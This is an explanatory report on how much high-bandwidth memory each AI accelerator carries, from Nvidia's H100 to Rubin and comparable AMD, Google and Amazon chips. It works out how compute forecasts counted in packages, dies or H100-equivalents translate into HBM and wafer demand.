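# High-bandwidth memory per AI accelerator and the memory supply that compute scenarios imply

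## Accelerators, their memory, and how scenarios count computing power

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the multiplications and additions in a neural network, many of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. Each accelerator is a package containing one or more compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and, right beside them, several blocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scenarios of AI's future usually give computing power as a number of these chips or as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. But HBM is a separate product made in different factories, and the amount in each package has grown from 80 GB on the H100 to 288 GB on Nvidia's latest. A forecast of chip numbers therefore also implies an amount of memory, even if the forecaster hasn't calculated it.

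### What the memory is for

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. An accelerator that runs the model needs the weights at hand, and it also needs a running record of the conversation, the key-value (KV) cache. For every token (a word or a piece of one) the model computes some intermediate numbers and keeps them, which saves it from working through the whole text again each time it adds a word. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this record for one conversation, in 16-bit numbers, as

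2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads (parallel channels of the record), d the count of numbers per head and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the model keeps both a "key" and a "value", the last because a 16-bit number takes two bytes. The part to notice is n: the record grows in step with the conversation. Meta's Llama 3, in the version with 70 billion parameters, has 140 GB of weights. Its cache is 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000.

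All users of a model can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache, so memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once. *FlashAccel* (2026), a paper on adding flash memory to accelerators, gives a worked example with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model. On an 80 GB H100, the weights take about 64 GB, which leaves 16 GB for eight conversations of 8,000 tokens at 2 GB each. With 288 GB, the same chip would have room for 112. That is fourteen times as many conversations with 3.6 times the memory, because the weights are stored only once. Bigger models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights, according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on serving models from several kinds of memory. The weights alone would need nine H100s or three 288 GB chips.

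Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the compute dies, matters because a model produces its answer one token at a time ("decode"), and for every token the chip has to read the weights and the cache from memory again. The model processes the prompt beforehand in a single pass ("prefill"), whose speed is usually limited by arithmetic instead. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second. In the Qwen example, producing one token for one user means reading 66 GB, which takes 22 milliseconds and limits that user to at most 45 tokens a second, however fast the compute die is. With eight users, the chip reads the weights once for all of them, plus eight caches. That comes to 80 GB and takes 27 milliseconds, for a total of about 300 tokens a second. More memory capacity therefore allows more tokens per second at the same bandwidth, because the chip can hold more users' caches at once.

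When an accelerator decodes for a single user, most of its arithmetic units are idle. An H100 can do about 330 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but this decoding needs only about one operation for each byte read. The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

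Training also fills HBM with weights, intermediate results, gradients and the optimizer's statistics, but it does far more arithmetic per byte. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes training as limited more often by computation than by bandwidth. It adds that reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers improve models, consists largely of generating text and so resembles decode.

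### Inside the package

HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks DRAM dies on a base die, eight in an "8-high" stack or twelve in a "12-high" one, and runs vertical connections through the silicon to carry power and data. More than a thousand wires connect each stack to the neighbouring compute die. Ordinary circuit boards cannot fit wiring that dense, so the stacks and compute dies sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its process for this assembly CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

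The memory stacks have to touch the edge of the compute silicon. Patel and colleagues explain that only two of the four edges are free for memory, since the other two carry connections to the outside. Designers therefore stack dies higher to add memory. An accelerator's memory is the number of stacks times the dies in each stack times the gigabytes on each die. The H100's five stacks of eight 2 GB dies hold 80 GB, while eight stacks of twelve 3 GB dies hold 288 GB.

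Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Counterpoint Research (2026) put their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, 33% and 18%, respectively. Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix since then. The brokerage Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as Kwon reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

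TSMC does most of the rest of the manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced logic, and it also does the CoWoS packaging. The same analysis found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. When supply is tight, a designer who wants more logic can outbid the makers of phones and PCs, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, but there are hardly any other buyers of HBM to outbid.

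The remaining option is to make more HBM, which means taking wafers, the 300 mm silicon discs on which all chips start, away from other memory. The three companies that make HBM also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, such as the DDR5 in servers and PCs. They can convert a DDR5 line to HBM by adding tools for the vertical connections and for the solder bumps between dies. They can also switch back. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in 2026 when it had trouble getting its newest generation, HBM4, through customers' tests, according to the market research firm TrendForce, which Kwon cites. HBM and ordinary DRAM therefore compete for the same wafers, and HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for each gigabyte.

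### Three ways to count compute, and two meanings of "how much"

The simplest method is to count the accelerator packages produced. Packages differ too much for this total to indicate computing power well, so forecasters tend to prefer other measures. One is die area, counted in units of one H100 compute die, so a package with two dies of that size counts as two.

Scenarios usually count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's processing performance as a number of H100s. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on computing power to the scenario AI 2027, gives figures for both chip area and performance. For 2027, it forecasts new chips with the total area of 25 million H100s and 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, which comes to 60 million H100e.

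These counts can diverge quickly. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% on the quarter before. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million, because the average TPU's performance had risen by a fifth in three months, to 2.5 H100e. A chip's value in H100e also depends on which arithmetic is compared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compared peak speeds on 8-bit numbers when it put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Dean uses Total Processing Performance, a measure from American export rules that weights speed by the length of the numbers.

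None of these versions accounts for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but 76% more HBM (141 GB), so a million of either chip counts as a million H100e. For some purposes this is a serious gap. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Dean calls processing performance a strong proxy for inference, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

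A forecaster also has to say whether a figure is a stock, meaning all accelerators in existence, or a flow, meaning what the industry produces in a year. Dean's 60 million H100e for 2027 is a flow, and the stock at the end of that year is 100 million. Only the flow draws on the year's memory supply, since older chips already have their memory. Multiplying the 100 million by gigabytes per chip would therefore overstate 2027 demand by two-thirds. If a stock grows by a factor g in a year and no chips retire, the flow is 1 − 1/g of the closing stock, or 56% at Dean's average growth factor of 2.25. Many published stock figures are also running totals of sales. Epoch AI notes, in an estimate of all the HBM bandwidth ever shipped with AI chips, that some of those chips may never go into service and that older ones wear out.

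### From chips to wafers

With a yearly flow of accelerators in hand, the memory calculation is short:

wafers needed per year = accelerators produced × GB per accelerator ÷ good GB per wafer

or, in symbols, W = N × M ÷ G. A "good" gigabyte is one that ends up in a working accelerator. Some DRAM dies fail, some stacks fail, and when the final packaging goes wrong the memory goes in the bin with everything else. N has to be a number of packages. If the scenario is in H100e, the forecaster must first divide by the performance of the average accelerator, as in the TPU case, where 2 million H100e came to 800,000 chips.

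The closest published calculation to this one is in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, which estimates HBM demand by multiplying the number of chips by gigabytes per chip and price per gigabyte, then dividing by the packaging yield. The result is in dollars because the best public figures for the size of the HBM market are in dollars. Dividing by gigabytes per wafer instead of multiplying by price per gigabyte gives demand in wafers.

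Epoch AI also corrects for timing. HBM goes into a package about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold, so some of this year's memory supply goes into chips sold next year. The faster sales grow, the larger this correction is. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If memory demand grows at that rate, a year's demand is about 15% higher than that year's chip sales would suggest.

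Suppose that in one scenario the industry produces a million accelerators a year, and that a wafer yields 1,000 good gigabytes (a round number for illustration only). Memory totals are large enough to measure in exabytes (EB). An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

| | 80 GB each | 288 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM per year | 0.08 EB | 0.288 EB |
| Wafers per year | 80,000 | 288,000 |
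| Wafers per month | about 6,700 | 24,000 |

Both columns have the same number of chips, but those in the second need 3.6 times the memory. They also need 3.6 times the wafers, but only because the example holds G constant. Memory makers fit more gigabytes on a wafer as their processes improve, which lowers the wafer multiplier somewhat. This effect is probably smaller than it once was. Ma and Patterson note that DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, and that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten.

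A newer chip also does more arithmetic than an older one, so a forecaster who counts in H100e needs fewer packages to reach the same total, which may offset some of the extra memory per package. Some forecasters do consider memory. Dean, for example, names HBM production as one of the two bottlenecks on chip supply. Do AI scenarios leave out the multiplier of 3.6, and does it matter if they do?

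## HBM carried by each accelerator, from H100 to Rubin

Memory per chip rose from 80 to 288 GB over five Nvidia products in three generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips (Nvidia also calls the B300 Blackwell Ultra). Rubin, the newest generation, began shipping in 2026. Nvidia often publishes memory as a total for an eight-chip server, which must be divided by eight to get the figure per chip. Its page for HGX, the eight-chip board that server makers buy, lists a rounded total of 2.1 TB for the B300 version. That is about 262 GB per chip, less than the 288 GB usually quoted. For Rubin, Nvidia also lists figures for a single chip, 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth.

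### Physical and usable gigabytes

Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 1,440 GB for the eight-chip server, or 180 GB per B200. Press articles usually give 192 GB, as does TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* for the version sold with Nvidia's own processor. Both numbers are right, because the package contains eight stacks of eight 3 GB dies, or 192 GB, and Nvidia makes 180 GB of it available to software in the eight-chip server.

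The B300 also has a gap between physical and usable memory. The server maker Supermicro lists 288 GB in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), with a footnote that this is the physical memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives 268 GB as usable. A likely reason is yield. If only 94% of a B200's memory has to work, Nvidia can sell packages in which part of a stack is faulty.

| | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
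|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume shipments from | late 2022 | mid-2024 | early 2025 | late 2025 | 2026 |
| Physical HBM | 80 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Usable HBM | 80 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB | 268 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Stacks | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stack height | 8-high | 8-high | 8-high | 12-high | 12-high |
| Gigabits per DRAM die | 16 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
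| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Source for capacity | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Supermicro, SemiAnalysis | Nvidia |

A supply calculation should use the physical figure, because SK Hynix has to make all 192 GB whether or not software can use them. Multiplying the number of B200s by 180 GB underestimates the memory needed by 6%, and multiplying the number of B300s by 268 GB underestimates it by 7%. These errors are small compared with others in this kind of estimate, but they always make the total too low. The Rubin column describes the version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The version in eight-chip servers seems to carry less memory.

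### Where the factor of 3.6 came from

Because capacity is a product of stacks, dies per stack and gigabytes per die, any increase splits exactly into those three factors.

| Step | More stacks | Taller stacks | Denser dies | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | × 1.2 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.8 |
| H200 to B200 | × 1.33 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.33 |
| B200 to B300 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| B300 to Rubin | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
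| H100 to Rubin | × 1.6 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 3.6 |

The three factors contributed almost equally to the rise. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the extra stacks account for 37% of it and the other two factors for about 32% each.

Nvidia increased memory from the H100 to the H200 without designing a new compute die. The Hopper die has connections for six stacks, but the H100 used only five, so for the H200 Nvidia filled the sixth position and switched to 24-gigabit DRAM. The B200 has room for eight stacks because a second compute die gives the package a longer edge for memory, although each die has four stacks beside it, compared with six for the H200's single die. For the B300, Nvidia kept the two dies and eight positions but replaced the 8-high stacks with 12-high ones, as the data-center company Introl describes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*.

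Rubin has new compute dies and a new memory generation, HBM4, but it has the same eight stacks of 36 GB as the B300.

The number of wafers needed depends on how much of the added capacity comes from more dies and how much from denser ones. An H100 contains 40 DRAM dies and a Rubin contains 96, a 2.4-fold increase, while capacity rose 3.6-fold. Rubin's memory would need 2.4 times the wafer area of the H100's if a 24-gigabit die took no more silicon than a 16-gigabit one, and 3.6 times if die area grew in proportion to capacity. The true multiplier is probably between the two.

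Capacity per chip grew by an average of about 38% a year from late 2022 to 2026. It grew by 53% a year over the three years to the B300, then stayed flat in the final year. Extending the earlier trend from late 2025 would have put the 2026 chip at about 440 GB. Nvidia announced 1 TB for the next chip, Rubin Ultra, but has reportedly reduced that figure since.

Bandwidth has its own three factors. It is the number of stacks times the data connections (pins) per stack times the speed of each pin, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

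bandwidth = stacks × pins per stack × gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

Rubin's memory bandwidth is 8 stacks × 2,048 pins per stack × 9.375 gigabits a second per pin ÷ 8 bits per byte, or 19,200 GB/s. Each H100 stack has 1,024 pins, which run at about 5.2 gigabits a second. The 5.7-fold rise in bandwidth from H100 to Rubin is the product of 1.6 times as many stacks, twice as many pins per stack and 1.8 times the speed per pin. Over four years, that is growth of 55% a year. Doubling the pins per stack was the main change from HBM3E, the memory on Blackwell chips, to HBM4.

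Memory capacity and bandwidth have not risen at the same rate. An H100 can read its whole memory once in 24 milliseconds, a B300 in 36 and Rubin in 15. The B300 takes longest because Nvidia gave it 50% more memory than the B200 but kept the bandwidth at 8 TB/s. When conversations fill the memory and the chip has to read all of it for every token, each user can get at most 42 tokens a second on the H100, 28 on the B300 and 67 on Rubin. The B300 was therefore an upgrade for operators who wanted more or longer conversations on each chip, while Rubin is an upgrade for those who want faster answers.

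### The revised Rubin specifications

Nvidia changed Rubin's bandwidth several times before the chip shipped. It was 13 TB/s when Nvidia first presented the design in 2025, according to TweakTown, and 22 TB/s by the launch at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page listed 160 TB/s for eight chips, or 20 TB/s each. A June 2026 Nvidia datasheet again listed 22 TB/s but marked all values as preliminary.

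Nvidia then lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s without an announcement. The technology press noticed in late October, including Amir (2026) in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) attributes the 13% cut to slower memory pins, which run at 9.375 gigabits a second instead of about 10.75. The links between chips are also 17% slower. Each chip's peak arithmetic speed and 288 GB of memory did not change.

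The eight-chip server, HGX Rubin NVL8, had larger cuts. Its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB, or 250 GB per chip, and its bandwidth fell 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s. The commentary site Nexithon Technologies (2026) infers in *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* that these chips have seven stacks instead of eight, since seven 36 GB stacks make 252 GB.

Nvidia has not confirmed this, but a missing stack seems the most likely explanation. Each chip in the eight-chip server has only 16.25 TB/s of bandwidth, close to the 16.8 TB/s that seven stacks would give at full pin speed. The chips could instead have all eight stacks with some of the memory switched off, as on the B300, but switching off part of every stack would not lower the bandwidth. A million Rubins would need 0.288 EB of HBM if they all went into 72-chip racks and 0.252 EB if they all went into eight-chip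 servers.

Nvidia told the press that the earlier bandwidth figures for Vera Rubin were development targets, and that the new, lower ones are what the system can sustain in volume production. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026) notes that the company did not say whether problems making or supplying HBM4 caused the change. Nexithon Technologies treats the missing stack as a supply decision, which is plausible but unproven.

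Nvidia lowered its HBM4 speed target from 10.75 to 9.4 gigabits a second per pin, which is still 17% above the industry standard of 8. More stacks will pass a test at the lower speed, so the cut may have increased the number of usable stacks, although each Rubin in a rack still needs eight. Nvidia had raised its target after first planning 13 TB/s per chip in 2025, and the final chip's memory bandwidth is still 48% above that first plan.

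### AMD, Google and Amazon

The other large designers have also increased the HBM on each accelerator, from different starting points. The capacities and bandwidths below are the makers' own specifications, except those for the MI455X, which come from Nexithon Technologies. The third column breaks each capacity down into stacks × dies per stack × gigabytes per die.

| Accelerator | Year | Build-up | HBM | Bandwidth |
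|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 8 × 12 × 2 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 (planned) | 12 × 12 × 3 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 6 × 8 × 2 | 95 GB | 2.8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 4 × 8 × 3 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 4 × 12 × 3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |

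AMD has used memory as a selling point against Nvidia. Its MI300X had 12-high stacks in 2023, two years before Nvidia used them, and 2.4 times the capacity of the H100. AMD's capacity per accelerator has since grown more slowly than Nvidia's, at about 31% a year to the MI455X, first through denser dies and then through more stacks. The MI455X has twelve stacks and is the only chip in the table with more than 288 GB. Its capacity is roughly what one would have expected for 2026 by extrapolating Nvidia's trend up to the B300.

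Google doubled the memory of its large TPU in two years, and Amazon increased Trainium's by half in one year, but both still offer less per chip than Nvidia. A Trainium3 has half the HBM of a B300. Google also makes smaller TPUs with much less memory. The v6e, released in 2024, has 32 GB, a third of what the v5p had the year before. A forecast based on the newest TPU would therefore have varied a lot depending on the month it was made.

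For these custom chips, an average across all units sold is therefore more useful than a list of models. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that total HBM demand from custom AI chips will grow 35-fold from 2024 to 2028 and average HBM per chip almost fivefold, which implies about a sevenfold rise in the number of chips. HBM per chip would grow about 50% a year, close to Nvidia's pace up to the B300. Part of that growth probably comes from the low starting point, since small TPUs made up much of the 2024 total. Counterpoint Research also expects HBM3E, the older generation, to supply 56% of these chips' memory in 2028, because it will be cheaper and easier to get than HBM4.

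By 2025 Nvidia, AMD and Amazon were all using 36 GB stacks of twelve 24-gigabit dies. Until memory makers can deliver 16-high stacks or 32-gigabit dies in volume, designers who want more memory on a chip have to fit more stacks, as AMD did.

### From the newest chip to everything shipped

A compute scenario always includes some older chips. Nvidia's sales shift quickly to new models, at least by revenue. By January 2026, a few months after the B300 began shipping in volume, it accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The newest chip is therefore a fair guide to the chips Nvidia sells each year, but not to the total stock, which changes more slowly.

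The best public estimate for everything shipped so far is of total memory bandwidth. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each chip shipped each quarter by that chip's bandwidth and summed the results for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Hopper was the hard part because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, and an H200 has 43% more bandwidth than an H100.

Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of Hopper shipments followed a logistic S-curve, the usual shape when a new product replaces an old one. In symbols the share at time t is

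s(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the level at which the share flattens out, t₀ the moment when it reaches half of that level and k the steepness of the change. The steeper the curve, the shorter the transition: going from 20% to 80% of the final level takes 2.77 ÷ k. Epoch AI did not choose one value for each of the three numbers. It drew many random combinations, calculated the shipments that each one implied, and gave more weight to those that agreed better with six pieces of public evidence.

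Four of the six are the H200's shares of Hopper shipments: about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third, 55% in the fourth and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI derived most of these figures from verbal descriptions. For example, the 25% is based on a TrendForce report that the H200's share remained limited that quarter.

The other two are totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 2 million H200s were made, based partly on a January 2026 American export rule that caps H200 exports to China at half of cumulative American sales. Bloomberg had reported that the cap could allow up to a million chips, which implies 2 million sold in the United States. As a check, Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 H200s in inventory, which would leave 1.3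 million shipped.

The two ways of reaching 2 million H200s are not quite consistent, because the export rule is based on sales and the Reuters figure covers chips not yet sold. If Nvidia had sold 2 million and still had 700,000 in stock, it would have made 2.7 million. This difference hardly affects the total bandwidth of 70 million TB/s. Replacing an H100 with an H200 adds 1.45 TB/s, so 700,000 more H200s among the Hoppers would add about 1 million TB/s.

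That total covers all AI chips shipped since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Under Epoch AI's alternative assumptions about which versions of each chip sold, the total ranged from 68 to 75 million TB/s and the annual growth factor from 4.0 to 4.5. Epoch AI describes the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough split of the growth in total bandwidth between more chips and more bandwidth per chip. From the H100 in late 2022 to the B300 in late 2025, bandwidth per chip grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. Measured from the older A100, which had 2 TB/s and still made up much of Nvidia's shipments in 2022, the factor is closer to 1.5. Dividing the total annual growth factor of 4.1 by these figures implies that the number of chips grew by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale,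 roughly three-quarters of the growth therefore came from more chips and one-quarter from more bandwidth per chip.

The share due to more chips is probably somewhat too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies, so some of the apparent growth is just chips entering the records. A running total that starts from zero also grows faster at first than yearly shipments do. In Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, total computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year over about the same period. Since Nvidia's 8-bit arithmetic per chip rose about as fast as its bandwidth from the H100 to the B300, the same division gives growth in chip numbers nearer 2.5 a year. Anything from 2.5 to 3 seems defensible.

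Epoch AI's total measures the combined memory bandwidth of all these chips, not their capacity, so the same total can correspond to very different amounts of HBM. Reaching 70 million TB/s would take 21 million H100s with 1.7 EB of HBM in total, just under 9 million B300s with 2.5 EB, or 3.6 million Rubins with 1.05 EB. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B300 but the same amount of memory, so as it replaces the B300, total bandwidth could double in a year in which memory makers shipped no more HBM than the year before.

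## Whether memory still rises when compute is counted in dies or H100-equivalents

A Rubin package has 3.6 times the HBM of an H100. Because it has two compute dies and the H100 has one, memory per die has risen only 1.8 times. Memory per H100-equivalent has fallen, because a Rubin does 4 to 18 times the arithmetic of an H100, depending on numerical precision.

| Physical HBM in GB | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
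|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per package | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Per compute die | 80 | 96 | 144 | 144 |
| Per H100e, 16-bit | 80 | 76 | 114 | 71 |
| Per H100e, 8-bit | 80 | 76 | 114 | 33 |
| Per H100e, 4-bit | 80 | 38 | 38 | 16 |

Each figure in the H100e rows comes from two divisions. Dividing the chip's peak speed by the H100's gives its value in H100e, and dividing its memory by that value gives the memory per H100e. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table of accelerator specifications, lists the H100 at 0.989 petaflops (PFLOPS, a thousand trillion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers and 1.979 on 8-bit ones. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4 PFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, or 4.04 H100e, so its 288 GB of memory comes to 71 GB per H100e. At 8 bits Rubin does 17.5 PFLOPS, or 8.8 H100e, which comes to 33 GB per H100e.

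For the B200, Dean gives 2.5 PFLOPS at 16 bits. The cloud provider Cudo Compute, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, gives 5 PFLOPS at 8 bits, based on Nvidia's announcements and third-party analysis. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 4-bit speeds for whole racks, which work out to 10 PFLOPS per B200 and 15 per B300. For the B300's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, the table uses the B200's figures. This is an assumption, based on Nvidia's upgrade having been to 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the last row uses its 8-bit speed.

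Counting dies is not quite the same as measuring die area. Dean's figures for the H100 imply a die of about 814 mm², and his forecast gave Rubin 2.4 times that area rather than twice. If so, Rubin has 120 GB per H100-sized area of silicon, a 1.5-fold rise. The 1.8 in the per-die row is therefore nearer the top of the range for a scenario based on die area.

When Nvidia's chief executive announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting each die as a GPU, as Epoch AI points out. Each package contains two dies, so the company had shipped 3 million packages, which hold 0.58 EB of HBM at 192 GB each. Multiplying 192 GB by the announced 6 million would double the estimate to 1.15 EB.

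### The choice of precision

In April 2025 Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 PFLOPS at 16 bits, which would have meant 48 GB of memory per H100e. Nvidia instead put most of Rubin's extra speed into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, where it is 3.5 times as fast as a B200, compared with 1.6 times at 16 bits. Dean's forecast was therefore 50% too high for 16-bit speed, but the sixfold gain over the H100 that it implied was too low for 8-bit speed.

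This matters for AI 2027 because Dean counts compute in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. The B200 scores 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, because its speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. Precision therefore makes no difference for these two chips, but Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4. American export rules use a chip's highest score, so under Dean's definition a Rubin is 8.9 H100e, with 33 GB of memory per H100e. By the same rule, a B300, which scores highest at 4 bits, is 3.8 H100e, with 76 GB per H100e.

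The 8-bit row is probably the best for Rubin. It agrees with the export-rule score, and Epoch AI also counts H100e in 8-bit operations, without the speed-up that chips can get from skipping zeros ("sparsity"). Nvidia's most prominent number for Rubin, 50 PFLOPS for inference, includes sparsity. Using it would lower the memory per H100e to 11 GB, mostly because the definition of an operation would change.

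How Nvidia sells the chip makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI notes that B200s and B300s in systems with Nvidia's own CPU are rated 10% faster than standalone ones, so a standalone B200 has about 84 GB per H100e, compared with 76 GB for a B200 in one of those systems.

Other accelerators vary more. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times the 8-bit operations of an H100, so its 192 GB come to 83 GB per H100e, close to the H100's own figure. AMD's MI300X has 145 GB per H100e at 16 bits, and Nvidia's H200 has 144. A fleet's average memory per H100e depends on which of these chips it contains, which a total in H100e does not show.

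### How large the error is in each unit

Suppose a scenario has the industry producing 10 million units of compute in a year, and someone estimates the HBM at 80 GB per unit, or 0.8 EB in total.

| If the 10 million units are | HBM needed if all are B300s | HBM needed if all are Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2.88 EB | 2.88 EB |
| Compute dies | 1.44 EB | 1.44 EB |
| H100e at 16 bits | 1.14 EB | 0.71 EB |
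| H100e at 8 bits | 1.14 EB | 0.33 EB |

The estimate is too low by a factor of 3.6 if the units are packages and by a factor of 1.8 if they are dies. If they are H100-equivalents (H100e) at 8 bits, it is too low by a factor of 1.4 for B300s and too high by a factor of 2.5 for Rubins, which began shipping about a year later. Memory per H100e rose in 2025 because the B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but is no faster at 8 bits. It fell by about 70% in 2026 because Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B300 and has the same amount of memory.

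A scenario that counts compute in H100e therefore doesn't understate memory by a factor of 3.6. If Rubin makes up most of a year's production, assuming H100 memory for each H100e would overstate the HBM needed, perhaps by a lot. This holds only while chips' arithmetic speed grows faster than their memory. A chip with Rubin's speed and 1 TB of HBM, the amount originally planned for Rubin Ultra, would have 113 GB per H100e at 8 bits, about the same ratio as a B300.

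### Less memory per unit of performance as a loss

This fall may not be a saving. If memory limits how much text a chip can generate, an H100e with 33 GB generates less text than one with 80 GB. Producing the assumed amount of text would then require more chips, and so more memory.

Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, describe decode as always limited by memory. In Epoch AI's model of inference, whether memory is the limit depends on the case, because the time to process a batch of users is either the arithmetic time or the data movement time, whichever is longer. The model assumes a rack of 72 B200s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, for users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back.

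Reading the weights once per token takes 868 milliseconds over 1,000 tokens, however many users there are. Each user's cache adds half a millisecond, while the arithmetic for each user's prompt and answer takes 1.5 milliseconds. With B users, the time in milliseconds is

t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

assuming that the rack works on the next batch's prompts while it generates the current answers. The two terms are equal at 869 users. Below that number bandwidth sets the pace, and above it arithmetic does. With prompts of 25,000 tokens the crossover comes at only 130 users, because the arithmetic for a prompt grows faster than its length.

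In practice, racks stay limited by bandwidth up to a higher number of users. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that they achieved 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth (the bandwidth figure also includes the effect of delays between chips). Using those percentages in the formula raises the crossover from 869 users to about 4,500. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its weights less often and the crossover falls. A busy operator could therefore be limited by either bandwidth or arithmetic.

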